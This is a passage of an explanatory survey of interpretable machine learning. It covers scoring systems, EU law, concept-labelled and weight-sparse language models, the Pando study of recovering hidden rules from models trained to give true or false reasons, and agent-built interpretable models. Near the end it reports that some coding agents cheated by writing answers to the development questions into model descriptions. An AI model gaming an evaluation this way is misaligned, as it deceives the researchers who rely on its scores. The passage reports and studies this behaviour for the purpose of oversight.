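One project cannot show how often this happens. The account comes from a leading advocate of interpretable models, and no second team tried to correct the same data using a black box and post-hoc explanations. Such explanations can expose problems in data too, and Rudin accepts that they did so for the X-ray network that relied on the word "portable". The readable pneumonia model also revealed something odd in its data, but Weld and Bansal do not report that correcting the problem improved accuracy.

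Corrected data also help every algorithm. After the engineer finds the missing tickets, the developer can train a boosted ensemble on the corrected data, and it may be more accurate than the sparse model. Rudin accepts using black boxes this way during development, to find out what level of accuracy is possible. The New York project is therefore a good reason to fit a readable model early and show it to people who know the subject. The developer can then choose the model for the final predictions by comparing the two after the corrections.

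### The work of making a good simple model

Rudin concedes that building a good interpretable model can take considerable effort. Analysts have to decide what users will find readable, build features that mean something to them, and solve a harder optimisation problem than a black box requires. One of Rudin's collaborators spent months trying to make a scoring system by hand, adding, removing and rounding items, before RiskSLIM helped. Many organisations have no analysts trained to do this work. Rudin thinks it is worthwhile for high-stakes decisions, because a flawed model costs more than an analyst's time.

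Computing time is a smaller problem. In Billa and colleagues' benchmark, GOSDT took about 100 times as long as the ordinary tree algorithm, and the additive neural network took even longer, but the researchers limited each final fit to five minutes on a single processor core. Liyanage and Thayasivam cut the EBM's training time on the income data from 240 seconds to 26 by changing its settings, and its AUC remained 0.929.

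Foundation models have made black boxes much easier to produce. According to Prior Labs, TabPFN-3.5 needs about two seconds of preparation per 1,000 training cases, compared with about 417 seconds to tune LightGBM, a program for boosted trees. A developer with little experience can now get a very accurate black box almost immediately, but building a simple model still takes someone who knows the subject. Developers are therefore more tempted to skip the simple model unless a customer or a law requires one.

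### Two proposals and European law

Rudin proposes two rules that depend on comparing the accuracy of black boxes and interpretable models. The first would ban black boxes where an interpretable model is equally accurate. The second, weaker rule would require reporting how accurate interpretable methods are. Rudin adds that selling a black box when an equally accurate interpretable model exists could count as a form of false advertising.

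The ban would work best where the two kinds of model are nearly equally accurate, as the Broward County results suggest they are for recidivism. It might change little elsewhere, because on most TabArena datasets a foundation model is at least slightly more accurate than an additive model, and a seller could argue that no equally accurate interpretable model exists. Lawmakers would have to decide how large a difference justifies a black box, and which data and measure of accuracy to use. A difference of 0.006 in AUC might not be worth giving up a model that a defendant can check.

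The reporting rule leaves that decision to the court or hospital, which would see both accuracy figures. However, the seller would probably fit the simple model and would have a reason to do it badly. Rudin expects the risk of criticism to encourage care, but critics would need to be able to repeat the comparison. The report would have to state the features, tuning, size limit and test data, and either outsiders would need access to the data or an independent body would have to run the test.

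The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and AI Act allow a lender to use a black box even if a three-rule model would be just as accurate, and do not require the lender to find out whether such a model exists. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. Rudin notes that the explanation these rules call for need not come from an interpretable model. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret the output, but this duty does not apply until December 2027 at the earliest. Billa and colleagues mention both laws among the reasons for the growing demand for interpretable models.

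## Images, text and language models

Nearly all the simple models so far work on tables whose columns already mean something, such as the number of prior offences. Photographs and documents have no such columns, so an algorithm that works on the raw data has to start from pixels or words.

### Rules about single pixels and words

MNIST is a standard collection of pictures of handwritten digits, each with 784 grey pixels. A decision tree three levels deep, fitted to these pixels, classified about 50 per cent of both training and test pictures correctly, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. Anyone can simulate the tree by comparing three grey values with three thresholds. But its splits make no sense, because a single dark pixel could belong to a 3, an 8 or a crooked 1. Shifting the digit slightly to the left might change the results of all three tests. The tree also has only eight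 leaves, so it cannot predict more than eight of the ten digits.

Another tree of the same depth used five features that people understand: the picture's average brightness, the brightness of the outline, the number of corners, and the digit's width and height. One of its tests predicts a 1 if the digit is less than 7.5 pixels wide, which makes obvious sense. But this tree classified only 33 per cent of the training pictures correctly, and extending it to ten levels raised that to only about 50 per cent. Better features would help, but someone would have to invent them, which is much harder for photographs of animals or tumours.

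A word carries more meaning than a pixel, but that meaning depends on the words around it. A rule that classifies a film review as negative if it contains "dull" will misclassify a positive review that says "never dull", and adding exceptions for "never", "hardly" and "anything but" soon makes the rule list long. A language model's task is even harder because it has to find suitable words to follow any text.

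One option is to give up on simulating the whole model by hand and build readable parts into a large network. A concept bottleneck model, introduced in 2020, first identifies named concepts in a picture, such as the colour of a bird's bill, and then uses them to predict the answer. People can follow the second step if it is simple enough, but the network that recognises the concepts is still a black box.

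### A language model with labelled concepts

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, extended this idea to Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs. They first labeled the training text, using software that divided it into about 11 billion short passages and marked each with concepts from a library of over 33,000. The library covers subjects as well as features such as tone. Language models named the concepts. In a small blind test, people rated how well different names fitted the words typical of a concept. The language models' names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

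Just before Steerling chooses a word, every candidate gets a score, which the network has to express as a sum:

score = share from named concepts + share from unnamed concepts + remainder.

The named concepts come from the library, and the network learns the unnamed ones during training to cover whatever the library leaves out. Because the score is a plain sum, a user can see how much a concept such as "football" added to the score of the word "goal".

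Any number can be split into two shares and a remainder, so the sum alone guarantees little. The developers therefore added training penalties that push the network to recognise the labelled concepts, keep named and unnamed concepts distinct, and leave little in the remainder.

Steerling is also trained differently from most language models. It is a diffusion model, which learns to fill in blanked-out words instead of always predicting the next word. Because its training included missing words, it is reasonable to ask what it would produce if a word of the prompt were absent. For an ordinary network, a blank may be unlike anything in its training data.

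Users can get three kinds of attribution for a passage that Steerling writes:

- *Input attribution* estimates how much each word of the prompt affected the passage. The method moves a word's numerical code in small steps from "blank" to its actual value and adds up the effects on the output.
- *Concept attribution* gives the amount that each concept added to the scores of the chosen words.
- *Training data attribution* lists the training passages that most resemble the output.

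Only concept attribution is exact. Input attribution relies on codes halfway between a blank and a word, although the network was trained only on blanks and whole words. Training data attribution measures similarity, and Madsen and colleagues do not claim that the passages it lists influenced the output.

Even concept attribution is exact only for the last step. It can show that "football" raised the score of "goal", but a network with billions of weights determined how strongly "football" was present. The concepts account for 87.6 per cent of the total size of the contributions to a score, but this includes the unnamed concepts, so the share a person could read is smaller.

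The developers trained Steerling on 1.35 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Its average benchmark score is within about 10 per cent of the scores of open models of similar size that were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. This comparison does not separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of less training. Madsen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training smaller models with and without the concept layer, over a thousandfold range of computing power. The layer slightly changed the rate at which the models improved with more computing power, and the loss in performance it caused did not grow with scale. Larger models were also better at recognising concepts.

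Madsen and colleagues say explicitly that they do not claim people can understand the entire model. Nobody could run it by hand, because processing a single token requires about 16 billion multiplications and additions, which would take some 500 years at one per second.

### Networks in which most weights are zero

Steerling's readable layer comes after most of the calculation. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to make the inner calculation readable as well. They trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on Python code. During training, they repeatedly set all but the largest weights to zero, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. As a result, each unit connects to only a few others.

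The researchers tested the models on 20 small tasks, such as closing a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they froze as many units as possible at their average values while keeping the error below a fixed limit. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and a person can work through it by hand. One unit responds to any opening mark. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. To close the quotation, a later part of the network uses the first unit to find the opening mark, copies the second unit's value from that position, and outputs the matching mark.

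Understanding a circuit also helped the researchers answer a new what-if question. One model chooses between one closing bracket and two by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. This average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the researchers expected the model to make mistakes on long lists, and it did. Ordinary networks of similar ability made the same mistake.

Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, but studying each one in detail still took about a day of work. They had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Sparse models are so inefficient to train and run that the researchers consider them "unlikely to ever reach frontier capabilities".

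Most of the weights remaining in a sparse model have no simple description. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model write short descriptions of when a weight matters. They switched the weight off except where the description applied, and checked whether this restored the network's performance on new text. They also ran the reverse test to catch descriptions that were too broad. By their strictest measure, 15.0 and 9.6 per cent of the sampled non-zero weights passed in two sparse models, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 per cent in two ordinary ones. Many of the weights that failed hardly affect the output, but only about a quarter of the most influential weights in the sparse models passed. A person can therefore simulate a circuit for one small task but not a whole sparse model.

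### Looking for a hidden rule

The opposing approach is to leave the network as it is and look for its rule afterwards. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on models whose rules they already knew. They generated random decision trees with one to four levels and trained 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma-2-2B, to follow them. Each input lists ten named features of a car, a film or a situation in which an AI system could break a safety policy, and the output is yes or no.

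The researchers trained a third of the models to add the true reason for each answer, such as "yes, because logging = Off". They trained another third to give a false reason based on features the tree does not use, and the rest to give no reason.

A more capable language model, GPT-5.1, then tried to work out each rule from the answers to ten random cases. In some conditions it also received the output of one interpretability method. Another language model applied the proposed rule to 90 new cases. The table shows the percentage of these new cases on which the rule gave the same answer as the model under study.

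| Help in addition to the ten cases | Trained to give true reasons | No reasons | False reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0 | 75.0 | 75.0 |
| Asking the model why | 81.8 | 76.4 | 73.1 |
| Gradients | 75.8 | 77.9 | 77.6 |
| Relevance patching | 79.4 | 79.7 | 78.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 72.0 | 74.9 | 74.9 |
| Circuit tracing | 70.7 | 73.3 | 75.5 |
| Search for matching trees | 76.3 | 77.1 | 78.5 |

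The researchers asked a model to explain its answer by supplying the beginning of an explanation, such as "yes, because", and letting the model continue. Gradients and relevance patching estimate how strongly each input feature affects the output. A sparse autoencoder describes the network's internal activity using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. Circuit tracing maps how such features influence one another. Each average has a margin of error of about two points.

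Asking the models for their reasons worked best when those reasons were true, but false reasons gave slightly worse results than the ten cases alone. Relevance patching was the most reliable method based on the network's internals, with a gain of about four to six points. Sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit.

The last row of the table gives results for a simple program that finds decision trees consistent with the ten cases and combines their predictions by vote. It uses neither the network's internals nor a language model. With false reasons, it did about as well as relevance patching, although it had the advantage of assuming that the rule was a tree.

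All the methods did much worse on larger trees. Among the models that gave no reasons, relevance patching led to 96.6 per cent agreement for one-level trees but 60.8 per cent for four-level trees, where every other method scored between 57 and 60 per cent. Always giving the more common answer would do almost as well. Relevance patching still helped to identify which features a four-level tree used, but GPT-5.1 could not reconstruct the thresholds and branches from ten cases.

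Anyone who had the planted tree could have predicted every answer, because Zhong and colleagues tested only cases in which the model followed it. An auditor who could choose the cases would probably do better than these methods did with ten random ones. But the rules were far simpler than those a real language model is likely to follow, and the features had names.

### Trees that pass on the hard cases

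A developer can also combine a readable tree with a black box. In the trees of Schwartz and colleagues, a leaf can defer a case to the black box. The penalty for deferring sets the balance between accuracy and coverage, the share of cases the tree answers itself. The results below are for a spam dataset that describes e-mails mainly by how often certain words occur.

| Cases the tree answers | Accuracy of the whole system |
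|---|---|
| None (black box alone) | 94.7% |
| 30.5% | 93.6% |
| 53.7% | 90.9% |
| 79.8% | 83.0% |

The tree can classify nearly a third of the e-mails with little loss of accuracy, but the loss grows steeply after that. The loss was smaller on other data. Averaged over 15 datasets, accuracy fell from 85.4 per cent when the tree had to classify at least a quarter of the training cases to 83.9 per cent when it had to classify at least three-quarters.

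For photographs, the researchers added a decision tree to a concept bottleneck. One network estimates 112 traits of a bird, such as the colour of its bill. The tree, which has a depth of eight, then uses these traits either to name one of 200 species or to pass the photograph to another network, which works directly from the pixels. When the tree classified 57 per cent of the photographs, the system was as accurate as a concept bottleneck that used a small network with about 60,000 weights instead of the tree.

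In one example, the tree correctly names a green kingfisher. A belted kingfisher gives the same results on the first four tests, but its back is grey, and it reaches a leaf that defers to the black box. The black box identifies it correctly, but without a reason that a user could follow.

The traits also come from a black box. Schwartz and colleagues point out that the path through the tree can describe the bird wrongly even when the predicted species is right. If the first network mistakes a shadow for a black breast, the tree treats the breast as black, and a user would have to look at the photograph to notice the error.

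### When the reader is a language model

AI agents now do much of the work of fitting and interpreting models. Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, therefore looked for models that a language model, rather than a person, can simulate. A coding agent, Claude Code or Codex, writes a program that fits a model to a table and prints a description of the result. The researchers' software measures how well the model predicts on 65 datasets, and a language model answers questions about it from the printed description alone. The coding agent receives scores for the predictions and the answers, changes the program and tries again, typically 50 to 200 times.

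The 200 questions include what the model predicts for a given input, which feature matters most, and which input would produce a given output. In one example, where the description is a linear formula with three features, the language model correctly calculated a prediction but failed to find an input that would give a specified result. People in the wine and mushroom experiment also found this kind of question harder than prediction.

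The coding agents worked with 43 of the questions, and the researchers kept the other 157 for the final test. Of those 157, the language model answered 17 per cent correctly for TabPFN-2.5, a tabular foundation model, 49 per cent for the EBM, 69 per cent for ordinary linear regression and 71 per cent for HingeEBM, one of the new models. HingeEBM predicted almost as well as TabPFN-2.5.

The researchers then gave four AI agents ten of the new models as tools for BLADE, a benchmark with a research question about each of 13 datasets. A language model scored the agents' analyses from 1 to 10 for correctness, completeness and clarity by comparing them with those of human experts. The new tools raised the average score by 72.5 per cent for GitHub Copilot with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which gained most, and by 7.9 per cent for Codex with GPT-5.3, the strongest of the four agents. Recommending existing packages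 of interpretable models changed the scores by less than 4 per cent in the cases the researchers report, so the gains did not come merely from telling the agents which tools to use.

Some coding agents cheated by writing programs that printed answers to the 43 questions in the model descriptions. The 157 held-out questions exposed this. A description may also not match its model, which is less obvious. For example, HingeEBM prints a single slope for each feature, but its predictions follow a line with bends. Its description looks like the model itself but is a post-hoc explanation, and a reader who used the slope to answer a what-if question could get the wrong answer.

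Singh and colleagues did not test whether people can use these descriptions. Many are short equations or tables, so people may be able to read some of them. Even if only an AI system could simulate a model, that could help people oversee it. An auditor could have the system search for strange patterns, such as a lower predicted risk for patients with asthma, and then confirm each one by running the model on a few cases. But the auditor would not know what the system had missed or left out. A defendant contesting a score would be in a weaker position, because they would have to trust one AI system's account of another, whereas they could check the three-rule recidivism model's prediction themselves.
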